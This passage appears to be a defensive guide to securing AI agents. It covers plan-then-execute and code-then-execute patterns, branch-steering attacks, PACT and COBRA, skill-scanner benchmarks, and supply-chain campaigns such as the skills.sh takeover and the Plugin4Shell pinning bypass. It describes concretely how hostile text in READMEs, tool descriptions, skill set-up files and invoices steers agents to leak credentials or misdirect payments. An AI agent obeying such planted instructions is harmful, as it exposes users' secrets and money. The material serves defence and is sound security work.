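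That is right about text in the results of actions, but hostile text can also reach the agent in other ways. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user may unknowingly paste an attacker's text into the request. *SPA* (2026) warns that a poisoned tool description can steer a model towards a compromised tool before the agent has read any output. The designer can prevent this by writing the descriptions or approving fixed copies of them. Even if hostile text does get in, it can only trigger calls that are on the list and pass the checks.

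The pattern also rules out many ordinary requests. If a customer asks for a refund on "whichever order arrived late", the agent has to check the delivery dates before picking an order number. An action-selector model cannot do that, so the designer must write a special action for late orders or send the customer to a person.

*Plan-then-execute* allows more. The model reads the user's request and commits to a sequence of actions before it reads anything else. As it carries out the plan, it may use the results of earlier actions to fill in the inputs of later ones. For "send today's schedule to my manager", the plan is to read today's calendar and then email the manager's address, with the body to be filled in from the calendar. A hostile calendar invitation cannot add a third action or, in this plan, change the address. The sequence of actions stays as the trusted plan set it, a property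 security researchers call *control-flow integrity*.

Because the plan leaves the message body blank, hostile text in an invitation could make the model write anything there, such as a request that the manager approve a payment. The more blanks a plan leaves, the more an attacker can control. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a plan limited to finding and moving files could put private documents on a public network drive, if hostile text determines which files are moved and where.

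The *code-then-execute* pattern replaces the plan with a program. Before reading outside text, the model writes code that calls the listed actions, stores their results and passes them on. For work that requires understanding text, such as tidying up the calendar entries, the program can call a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The program can also repeat an action for each item in a list or take different steps in different cases, which suits a task like telling a varying number of colleagues about a holiday. But the interpreter that runs the program must accept only the listed actions, because an ordinary Python interpreter with access to files and the network would allow unrestricted code execution again.

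### Attacks that follow the plan

Hostile text can do harm in both patterns without giving the model any instruction. *SPA* gives the example of a plan to transfer money in which the agent takes the destination from a document containing the attacker's account number. The agent makes the transfer the user asked for, but to the wrong account. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that such attacks often get past defences that verify only the type of action, because the type is correct.

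Programs with branches have a further weakness, because an attacker can influence which branch runs. Suppose the shop's program refunds an order if the customer's photograph shows damage, and otherwise sends a refusal. A customer who uploads a picture of somebody else's broken vase gets the money, even though the program runs exactly as written. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering*. The paper describes attacks on computer-use agents, which work through screen images, clicks and keystrokes. An attacker puts fake buttons on a page to send the agent down a dangerous branch of its own plan.

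Computer-use agents need plans with many branches, since nobody can know in advance what a web page will display. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine fields, including bank transfers and changes to medicine doses. On the 74 attack cases that ordinary agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and still succeeded 89.5% of the time against one that fixed its plan in advance and separated the planning model from a quarantined model.

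The proposed remedy, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent reads any outside content. A trusted model call lists the addresses and tools that the branch may use and the values that it may send. If the plan needs a sensitive value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA prompts the user. While the program runs, ordinary code checks every outgoing web request and MCP call against the current branch's limits. When the program moves to another branch, the previous branch's permissions expire.

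With COBRA, none of the benchmark's 199 attack cases succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of the plain two-model design's success on tasks without an attack. But Zingrillo and colleagues wrote both the benchmark and the defence, and they counted an attack as successful when a harmful action broke the limits in force at that moment. The result is therefore good evidence that the code enforces the limits, but weaker evidence that the limits match what users want. COBRA also checks only web requests and MCP calls, so it doesn't check a click that changes something on the local computer without sending a request. Limits on a branch would not expose the photograph of the vase either, though they would keep the false refund under £100 and send it to the original card.

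### Which inputs may come from outside text

In most of these attacks, outside text supplies an input that it should not control. Blocking every call with an input from an untrusted source would be a simple defence, but it would also block useful work. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a boss. The page should determine the body of the email but never the recipient.

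Fan and colleagues prove that a check which treats the call as a single unit cannot both block attacks and allow legitimate calls. For example, in one call to the mail tool, the body comes from the page and the recipient from the user. In another, the page supplies the recipient too. Both calls contain untrusted input, so a check based only on whether any input is untrusted must allow both or block both. Allowing both lets the attacker redirect the email, while blocking both prevents the user from sending the summary.

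The PACT system gives each input to a tool call a role. A *target* is a destination such as an email address or a file path, a *command* is something a computer will execute, and *content* is the text that the action carries. The other three roles cover passwords and keys, inputs that select an object, and settings that change how the tool behaves. PACT also ranks sources by trust, with the user above tool output and outside material, such as web pages, at the bottom. When the agent combines values, the result gets the lowest rank among them. A call may run only if every input meets the minimum rank for its role. An address assembled from the user's words and a web page counts as outside material, so PACT blocks mail to it.

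A deterministic check of this kind is only as reliable as its labels. Language models rewrite what they read, so a program often has to guess where a value came from. Fan and colleagues tested their automatic labelling on 20 real MCP tools, and it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time. In doubtful cases it defaults to the less trusted source, so some mistakes will block legitimate calls rather than admit attacks. The finite action calculus has the same problem. In an example from Bhattarai and Vu, hidden text in a PDF instructs a research assistant to email a secret key, and σ denies the call because the key is labelled confidential. If the label were lost when the model copied the key into a draft, σ would not deny the call on those grounds.

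When the list of actions is small and fixed, a designer can assign the roles by hand and avoid much of the guesswork. The shop's refund action has one input, a number that the code checks against the customer's own orders, so it doesn't matter who suggested the number.

Another possibility is to train a system to make these judgements. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that learns from past outcomes whether to release a proposed action. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a line directing the money to account C. The amount may come from the invoice, but the payee must come from the user. The controller learns this distinction rather than enforcing it with a fixed rule, so the theorem about σ does not cover it. Even a perfect rule about payees would not stop whoever wrote the invoice from inflating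 the amount, but a ceiling on payments would limit how far they could.

### Harm through permitted actions

None of these checks can make a permitted action harmless. Bhattarai and Vu note that a user who is allowed to send email can send harmful email, and that their theorem covers only actions the policy forbids. Fan and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from PACT's guarantee, including one in which the model picks a dangerous tool and fills it only with trusted values. An action called "cancel all open orders", for example, needs no input from the attacker. The designer can leave such an action off the list or require a person to confirm each use.

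The other exclusion is harmful text in an input that may contain outside content, such as the body of the email to the manager. A hostile invitation could cause the agent to write a false request there, or to hide private information in invisible characters. The email comes from a colleague's real address, so the manager has little reason to doubt it. If the manager also uses an agent to read mail, the text may inject that agent too, and the possible harm then depends on the second agent's list of actions. The shop avoids the problem by letting its agent send only prepared messages. The schedule agent could be limited in a similar way if ordinary code copied the times from the calendar and left out the titles and descriptions, which strangers can write. The manager would then see when the user is busy but wouldn't see the reason.

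## Checking connectors and other extensions before approval

Most offices will use ready-made connectors for the schedule agent's calendar and mail rather than write their own tools. The fixed list of actions is then only as safe as the third-party code that carries them out. Before approving a connector, skill or other extension, the office must either check it or rely on a directory whose operator has checked it.

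### Reviewing one connector

For a calendar connector, a reviewer could work through five steps:

1. Identify the publisher. The reviewer finds out which company or person runs the connector, and whether its web address belongs to the calendar service. This takes minutes, and an unknown account offering a "Google Calendar" connector is a good reason to stop here.
2. Read the code and the written instructions, including the tool descriptions, since the model will read those too.
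3. Compare the permissions that the connector requests with its stated purpose. Reading a calendar doesn't require the right to send mail or delete events.
4. Run it on fake data. The reviewer connects it to a test account with invented appointments and planted passwords, then records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts.
5. Approve the narrowest permissions that still let the agent do the task. The schedule agent needs read-only access to one calendar, so the reviewer grants that and switches off the connector's other tools.

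Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections*, written for customers of a workplace app, points out that narrow permissions still help if a trusted server turns malicious, because an agent can't pass on content it can't access.

Harmful behavior is hard to find by reading an extension's files because an attacker can spread it over several of them. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill presented as a fix for remote-access problems. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a "diagnostic bundle". A configuration file copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into the bundle and sets the upload address, and a script uploads whatever the bundle contains. A reviewer who opens only the script sees an ordinary upload.

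A skill's instructions need as much attention as its code. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent software typically passes a skill's text to the model as if the user had typed it. When a server runs on the publisher's own computers, the reviewer may have no code to read, so the test run and the permissions matter more. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends treating remote tools outside its directory as untrusted and running them on fake data first.

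A clean test run is only limited evidence that an extension is safe. Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills in a container that held planted credentials. The credentials leaked in one of 150 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 12 of 236 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were given different sets of skills, so their leak rates are not directly comparable. Most runs leaked no credentials even though every skill was malicious. Some of the attacks had other aims, and in some runs the model detected the threat and did not carry out the attack. A more compliant model might not have stopped. Reviewers should therefore check what the agent attempted and what it warned about, as well as whether planted credentials leaked.

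One approval can also cover many people. At Dartmouth, a US college, once a Claude connector has passed review, other users can install it without another review unless its scope changes. This saves a lot of repeated work, but a reviewer's mistake can affect the whole college.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories check

Most individual users will never do all of this and will rely on a curated directory instead. Anthropic runs one for Claude and publishes its admission rules in a directory policy. OpenAI runs one for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and publishes its admission rules in its *Plugin guidelines*. OpenAI uses "plugins" to mean packages that may contain MCP servers, skills or both.

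| Subject | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Paid subscribers can submit; they must control the addresses their connector uses, but need not prove it through domain records | Only people or organisations whose identity OpenAI has verified |
| Text that the model reads | No hidden or encoded instructions, and none that fetch further instructions from elsewhere | No overriding of safeguards, concealed behaviour or steering of the model away from other plugins |
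| Open-ended tools | Reading and writing in separate tools; free-form queries allowed if the description names the service | A separate tool for each operation; no general-purpose tool that reaches unlisted ones |
| User data | Only what the tool needs; nothing from Claude's memory or chat history | Only what the task needs; no passwords, payment-card details or protected health records |
| Money | No transfers without Anthropic's written permission | No money transfers or investment trades |

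Anthropic's directory would probably exclude the shop's refund action, because the rule on money also covers software that executes financial transactions for users. The shop would have to write the action itself or add a custom connector, which Anthropic doesn't review.

Developers are expected to follow these rules, but Anthropic doesn't check every connector closely. It scans each submitted server automatically and, by default, lists it under the label "Community". It may then select a connector that looks highly useful for "Verified" review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Because selection depends on how useful a connector looks, an obscure but risky one, such as a connector with access to a company's entire file store, might never get this review. Anthropic still lets Claude suggest any connector in the directory during a chat.

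According to an Anthropic help page, verification "isn't a security audit", and the developer can change the tools afterwards. Another copy of that page, *Connector verification*, describes Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security", which readers could easily take to mean a security audit.

OpenAI scans skills automatically, and developers whose servers need a login must supply a demo account for testing. Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which involves a review for qualities such as reliability and usefulness, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. The guidelines don't commit OpenAI to reading a server's source code or testing how it responds to an attack. oracore.dev's *OpenAI service terms put app risk on users*, a secondary summary, reports that the service terms describe third-party apps as unverified by OpenAI and leave the risk with the user.

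Both companies require developers to label their tools as read-only or destructive where the label applies. Anthropic's Claude can run a tool labeled read-only without asking the user, but it always asks before running one labeled destructive. Anthropic says that missing labels account for 30% of rejections. Missing labels are easy to find, but someone has to test the tool to discover a false one. If a developer labels a tool that deletes events as read-only and nobody notices, the agent may delete events without asking. OpenAI warns developers that labels do not replace permission checks or human confirmation, and Notion says that it hasn't verified the labels on servers that its customers add themselves.

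### How much automated scanners catch

Since both companies begin with automated checks, a lot depends on what such checks can find. Real malicious skills make a poor test because so many are alike. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 from ClawHub and its archives, and two accounts had published 81% of them. To cover more kinds of attack, the team generated further examples:

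1. They defined 108 combinations of where the attack sits (in code, in instructions or split between them), what it does and how the attacker inserts it.
2. For each combination, a language model wrote attacks into skills modelled on harmless ones.
3. A coding agent loaded each skill in a container and received an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded the files, programs and network addresses involved.
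4. The skill entered the benchmark if the recorded behaviour matched the intended attack, or if a second model judged with at least 70% confidence that it did. Otherwise the first model got feedback and tried again, up to three times.

This produced 3,214 working examples from 3,757 candidates. With the 703 real skills and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, the benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills. The team added 4,000 benign ones, chosen from the most downloaded on ClawHub, and ran nine scanners in 12 configurations. The results for six of these show the range:

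| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

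The top three scanners use a language model to work out what a skill is for. They catch far more attacks than the others, but they also flag many popular skills that appear harmless. Guo and colleagues attribute this to attacks resembling routine set-up steps.

VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate how often it flags benign skills. The benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal, so many that it would have flagged had presumably been excluded. Guo and colleagues also treated the skills as benign because they were popular and had passed the screening, so a few of the other scanners' "false" alarms may have been right.

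On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9%. It caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered known malware, which made up most of the set, but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. A buyer who tested scanners only on the last big malware campaign would miss this weakness.

Most scanners have more trouble detecting attacks written as instructions than attacks written in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest scanner also collapses on attacks written as instructions, but the detailed results don't support this, since Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of them.

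Chen and colleagues built SkillsMetric to find out how far a scanner can get without running the skill or consulting a language model. It gives each skill a score out of 100, based on five things:

- dangerous commands and keywords
- text with the unusual statistics of encoded data
- signs that the skill reads a secret, transforms it and sends it out
- odd combinations of software libraries
- differences between what the skill claims to do and what its code does

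SkillsMetric raises an alarm at a score of 25 or more. In a test on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones that the team created, it caught 62% of the malicious skills, and 63% of its alarms were correct.

It caught 93% of the skills that sent data out but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files. Those skills used the same commands as a legitimate clean-up script, so only the choice of folder made them harmful. It caught five of the 12 prompt injections and 28% of the skills that ran a remote script. Running a remote script was the most common technique among the 157 real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

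Chen and colleagues then used SkillsMetric to score 138,133 real skills, and it flagged 1.75% of them. They checked the highest scorers by hand and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners. The scan covered only each skill's SKILL.md file, so it would have missed anything in the accompanying scripts.

Reviewers can also run a skill and watch what it does. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes SkillDetonate, a detector from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It runs each skill in a sandbox, marks sensitive data when the skill reads it, and follows the mark through files, programs, network traffic and the agent's own text. SkillDetonate caught 97% of synthetic attacks while wrongly flagging about 2% of harmless skills, and it caught 87% of real malicious skills. The same researchers found that disguised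 skills passed most of the scanners they tested.

SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes per skill, which is acceptable for a check that runs once before installation. It monitors only what the agent does during the test, so it misses any attack the agent doesn't carry out then. Help Net Security gives this as the main reason SkillDetonate missed some real skills.

A newer scanner also did worse on real skills. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a language model small enough for an office to run on its own machines, so private code need not leave them. They measured an F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right, up to a maximum of 1) of 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.807 on a benchmark of confirmed real-world attacks.

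### How many alarms are real

Even a good scanner can raise mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a directory scans 100,000 skills with a detector that catches 87% of malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The malicious share could be 0.16%, as in Liu and colleagues' large crawl, or 11.9%, as in Koi's count of ClawHub during the ClawHavoc attack.

| Out of 100,000 skills | 0.16% malicious | 11.9% malicious |
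|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 11,900 |
| Malicious and flagged | 139 | 10,353 |
| Harmless but flagged | 1,997 | 1,762 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | 6.5% | 85% |
| Malicious and not flagged | 21 | 1,547 |

If a fraction *p* of skills are malicious, and the scanner flags a fraction *d* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, then the malicious share of flagged skills is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

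At the lower rate, reviewers must examine about 15 flagged skills to find one that is malicious. If each review takes half an hour, the 2,136 flagged skills would occupy one person for about six months. After a few hundred false alarms, that person might well start approving skills without checking them properly. At the higher rate, most flagged skills are malicious, so the directory could block them all automatically and have reviewers handle appeals.

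But at the higher rate, the detector still misses 1,547 malicious skills, about 1.8% of the skills it passes. A user picking at random would be safer with an unscanned skill from the quiet index than with a scanned one from the marketplace under attack.

When malicious skills are rare, reducing false alarms helps reviewers much more than catching more attacks. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, catching all of them would raise the malicious share of flagged skills only from 6.5% to 7.4%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to about 12%. At the false-alarm rate Sentry's scanner had on MalSkillBench, reviewers would have to examine about 150 flagged skills for each malicious one.

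These calculations assume that a false-alarm rate from a test also holds in a real directory, and it may not. SkillDetonate's 2% comes from the synthetic test, while its 87% comes from real skills. The MALSKILLS scanner had a false-alarm rate of 5% on a benchmark of 200 skills, which would mean about 7,500 false alarms across the 150,108 skills that Wang and colleagues later scanned. It flagged only 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of those as malicious, so there were at most 220 false alarms, or about 0.15%. The harmless skills in the benchmark may have looked more suspicious than most. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the scanner missed, and the registries had not yet confirmed the 400. An operator would do better to measure the false-alarm rate on its own submissions before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

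### What remained on ClawHub after screening began

After the attacks in early 2026, ClawHub, an open marketplace for skills, began scanning published skills with VirusTotal and its own ClawScan and blocking downloads of those flagged as malicious. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for financial charts. They used the fake prerequisite already known from ClawHavoc, but ClawHub's automated audit passed one and returned no verdict on the other.

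A third skill contained a file too large for many scanners to process. The software company JFrog had publicly described the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May, and VirusTotal rated it clean. A marketplace could avoid this by holding back any skill its scanner could not read in full.

The other two contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, it fetched a product list from the publisher's server and told the agent always to recommend the publisher's referral links. The other, letssendit, instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token. There is little in either for an antivirus engine to detect, but a person checking them against a written policy would have good grounds to reject them. Anthropic, for example, bans sponsored content and cryptocurrency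 transfers from its directory.

ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them, and on 1 June it announced that the chip company NVIDIA would help with screening. The five skills are only those that Unit 42 found and chose to describe, so they don't show how often the screening fails. Unit 42's parent company also sells products against such threats. Still, the cases show that an unsafe skill could get a "Pass" on ClawHub's audit page, even when it used a well-known trick.

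### A sound connector can deliver a poisoned document

An attack can reach the agent through a connector that has passed every check, as with the GitHub exploit on OWASP's list. Anthropic writes that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data" and gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks but loads a poisoned README, the introductory document of a software project, into the model's context.

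Suppose a developer asks an agent how to install a public project. The connector fetches the README, as described. A stranger has added a paragraph to the installation steps that tells the agent to collect the developer's access keys and send them to an outside address. The connector's reviewer could not have caught this paragraph if it was added after the review, and would have been unlikely to find it earlier among the millions of documents the connector can reach.

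The agent's operator can scan each document as it arrives. Anthropic does this in some of its products, using a classifier that can be a small, fast model. The scan causes delay and will miss some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to searching the logs afterwards. If a poisoned document steers the agent into leaking data, the leak appears in the log only as a successful, authorised call.

The main model may also refuse to follow the text. Anthropic reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. An attacker who can edit public documents may get that many tries.

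Before approval, a reviewer can still check who can write to the data source. Only staff can edit an internal handbook, for example, while anyone can propose text for a public project. This matters most when the agent has other tools that could do harm. The same GitHub connector may be reasonable for an agent that only answers questions on the developer's screen, but a bad idea for one that can also read the developer's keys and send mail.

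## Changes to an extension after approval

An approval covers an extension as it was when the reviewer looked at it. An office that approved a calendar connector in May may be running something different in July, even if nobody there has touched it. This can happen in several ways:

- The publisher releases an update, and the agent installs it automatically.
- Control changes hands. The publisher may sell the extension, or an attacker may steal the publisher's account or take over the repository that holds the code.
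- A component that the extension depends on changes. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a project that borrows an automated build step from another project's main branch. Each run executes whatever is on that branch at the time.
- The extension tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page, and someone replaces the page.

Approved settings can change too. Canyon Road, which sells protective software, lists a flaw called MCPoison that the security firm Check Point reported in August 2025. The flaw let an attacker alter an MCP configuration after the user had approved it, and the altered version ran code every time the user opened the project.

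### Local and remote extensions

A local extension is a set of files on the user's machine, so a reviewer can read them, keep a copy and check later that they haven't changed. A remote extension runs on the publisher's computers, and the user's machine stores little more than a web address and a login. Most MCP servers in Ox Security's survey were remote.

The publisher of a remote extension can change how it behaves without changing anything on the user's machine. As Red Hat points out, no new code enters the user's repository, so the change triggers no review or automated tests. A remote calendar connector could start copying every appointment to another company while keeping the same name and description and giving the schedule agent the same answers as before.

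If the publisher offers a version that the office can run itself, running that version makes later checks much easier, but the office then has to maintain it. Running the files locally is not enough if they direct the agent to instructions stored elsewhere.

### AIR's test skill

The security firm AIR, which sells its own vetted marketplace, published a test of this weakness in June 2026. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the test from AIR's report and from traces on GitHub.

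AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview the user about a brand and then design a web page. It relied on Stitch, a real design tool from Google. Before the interview, the skill instructed the agent to consult the Stitch documentation and treat it as "the ground truth", install the software if it was missing, check the user's access key and make a test call. It also instructed the agent not to bother the user with technical details.

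Hoppe notes that an honest author would write much the same guide for a new product. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which contained the product's name but belonged to AIR, not Google. After the skill passed its checks, AIR replaced the page at that address, and agents using the skill got the new instructions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, had marked the skill safe. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement, and the firm says it reached about 26,000 agents. The replacement instructions were deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address.

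A reviewer could have caught the trick by checking who owned each address in the skill. Strictly applying Anthropic's directory rule against instructions that fetch further instructions would also exclude the skill, but it would exclude many legitimate skills that link to their documentation as well. An office can instead save the linked pages alongside the skill and point the links at the saved copies.

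### The skills.sh campaign

In July 2026, attackers changed the skills themselves. They used skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, from the research arm of a company that sells security for agents, traces the campaign to one GitHub account:

- **2 July:** The account set up a web address and a GitHub organisation with names close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. It then copied Paperclip's entire source code, including a set of useful skills.
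- **5 July:** The copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still unchanged. One already showed 2,264 installs.
- **6 July:** The account added malicious code to the copied Paperclip program but left the skills alone.
- **11 July:** It added a file of set-up instructions in seven places among the skills. The file told agents to download a script from the attackers' server, run it and delete it.
- **30 July:** It changed the copied program so that installing it ran malicious code automatically.
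- **2 August:** Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

On a Mac or Unix machine, the script checked 127 places for access keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent what it found to the attackers.

The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. The agent opened the set-up file only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and some skills pointed to that file only through another skill. Authors often split instructions this way so that the agent loads only what it needs. But anyone who reread only the main files after the update would have missed the malicious command.

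By 2 August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole group of skills. This figure counts installs rather than people, and Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were. Several skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each. If everyone had installed all six of the leading skills, the total would represent at most about 280,000 people, and fewer if some installs were repeated or automated. Installing a skill did not run the script unless the agent then followed the set-up file.

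Press accounts, such as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, describe attackers who waited for a solid download count before adding the malicious instructions. But most of the 1.7 million installs probably came after the skills turned malicious. On 11 July, the registry's 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installs across six skills, and even a full week at that rate would total only about 326,000. The six clean days still helped the attackers, because the skills were already trending on the day they changed.

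### How pinning works

Pinning keeps later changes by the publisher from reaching the agent. It works as follows:

1. A reviewer examines one version of the extension.
2. Software calculates a cryptographic hash of that version, a short string that depends on the entire content. Changing a single character of the content gives a different hash.
3. The office or marketplace records the hash next to the address of the extension.
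4. To install the extension, the agent downloads the version with that hash.
5. The agent calculates the hash of what it actually received and refuses to install it unless the two match.

The publisher can then release updates, but the agent keeps the approved version until someone approves another and changes the recorded hash. A user who had pinned the copied Paperclip skills on 5 July would have kept the clean set-up instructions.

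### Plugin4Shell: agents that skipped the last check

Four widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, left out the fifth step. *Plugin4Shell*, a disclosure by the firm AIR on 17 September 2026, explains how an attacker could make any of them install different code from the version that a marketplace had pinned.

The flaw arose from how Git, which stores most plugin code, handles names. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a 40-character hash. It also has branches, which are named lines of development that change as programmers add code. A branch name can look exactly like a commit hash, and if both exist, Git uses the branch.

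An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore create a branch named after the approved hash, put malicious code on it and make it the default branch. When the agent requested the approved hash, Git supplied the branch, and the agent reported that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI requested the code differently, but an attacker could get the same result with a branch named FETCH_HEAD, Git's label for whatever it last downloaded.

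The attack could also reach plugins that people had already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, downloading them again when the marketplace approves a new version. The attacker could submit a harmless update, wait for approval, and then create a branch named after the new hash. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the user does nothing.

To use the trick, the attacker must control the repository. They can publish a harmless plugin and make it malicious later, or take over somebody else's repository. AIR says attackers had hijacked 925 skills already in use through such takeovers, affecting 134,000 agents, but these are again the firm's own figures.

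The risk also depends on where a plugin is hosted. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, while Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow them, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). Apart from Gemini CLI, only agents with a plugin hosted outside GitHub were open to this attack, and that group is probably much smaller than the millions of affected agents in AIR's headline.

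AIR found the flaw in May, built working attacks against all four agents and told the vendors in June. Their responses differed:

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August | The list of changes names the new check |
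| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | None found as of 27 September | GitHub says its platform blocks the look-alike names |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | None planned | Google is retiring the product and directs users to Antigravity |

The release notes and dates come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), for which the technology site checked the vendors' own pages. Anthropic's notes gave users no reason to update quickly. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports AIR's researchers' reply to GitHub that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Antigravity avoids the flaw because it lacks the pinning system that the attack defeats, but this also means its users can't rely on that system to keep a plugin at a reviewed version.

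*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the missing check as a single line of code. The check has to be in the agent because the agent installs the plugin. A marketplace that accepted only plugins hosted on GitHub would not protect Gemini CLI.

### What pinning cannot do

Pinning preserves whatever the reviewer approved, including any attack the reviewer missed. Someone who pinned the copied Paperclip skills on 12 July would have kept the malicious instructions even if the attackers had later removed them. Ox Security's figures on first versions suggest that attacks present from the start may be more common than attacks added later.

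The hash also covers only the files used to compute it. It doesn't cover web pages that the agent reads later, a remote server's behaviour, or packages that the agent's own code downloads as it runs. Nor does it cover dependencies that the extension downloads separately, so each of those needs its own pin.

Pinning also keeps old bugs in place. An office that had pinned Amazon's MCP server for PostgreSQL at a version before the September fixes would have stayed exposed until someone noticed the fixes, reviewed the new version and changed the pin. Automatic updates would have delivered the fixes sooner, but they would also have delivered any malicious update.

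Waiting a set time before accepting a new version is a common compromise, because the delay gives other people time to find an attack. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026), GitHub has announced a firewall for npm packages that can block brand-new releases before they reach a developer's computer or a coding agent, and customers can set the length of the delay.

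How well a delay works depends on how quickly someone detects the malicious change. The account behind the skills.sh campaign also published two malicious packages on PyPI, and researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Waiting a day would have avoided both. The skills remained available for three weeks after they turned malicious, so even a two-week delay would have let them through. A delay can also hold back security fixes, so the office needs a quick way to review urgent ones.

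### Keeping an approval up to date

The office with the calendar connector could maintain its approval in five steps.

1. **Keep its own copy.** The office stores the reviewed files, their dependencies and any linked instructions in a repository that it controls, called a mirror, and lets agents install only from there. An attacker who takes over the publisher's repository then can't reach the office's agents directly. The mirror should accept only versions that the office has reviewed. If it copied every branch from the publisher automatically, it could copy the branch used in Plugin4Shell too.
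2. **Check the hash whenever the agent loads the extension.** A check at installation doesn't reveal files that someone changes on the machine afterwards. The program doing the check should cover every file, including secondary instructions like the ones in the copied Paperclip skills, and refuse to load the extension if anything differs. The agent must not be able to edit the recorded hash.
3. **Compare the tool descriptions of remote servers.** At approval, the office saves each tool's name, description and permitted inputs. Each time the agent connects, ordinary code compares the current versions with the saved ones and disables any tool that has changed until someone has looked at it. This catches a new hostile instruction in a description. It doesn't catch a server that keeps the same descriptions but starts copying the user's data, so the office should also repeat the test on fake data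 from time to time. Even that may miss a server that treats test accounts differently.
4. **Review every change.** The reviewer compares the old and new versions, follows references to other files and checks any new web address or permission. A change of owner should prompt a review even if the code is identical, because the next update will come from someone the office has not assessed.
5. **Prepare to revoke the approval.** The office keeps a list of which agents have which extension and version, and a way to disable an extension on all of them at once.

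*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends turning off automatic updates for plugins if the agent doesn't fully verify what it installs. The agent program itself still needs to be updated promptly, because users received the Plugin4Shell fixes through its updates.

### Revoking an approval

Removing a malicious extension from a marketplace stops new downloads but leaves installed copies in place. TechRadar reports that after Vercel and GitHub removed the copied Paperclip skills, users still had to delete them from their own machines. Zenity Labs warns that the skills' instructions may also survive in other repositories and on sites that collect skills.

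The office should therefore disable the extension on every agent, delete the files and remove them from its mirror, so that no automated process reinstalls them. It should also keep the hash on a list of blocked versions, although changing one character in the files would get past that list.

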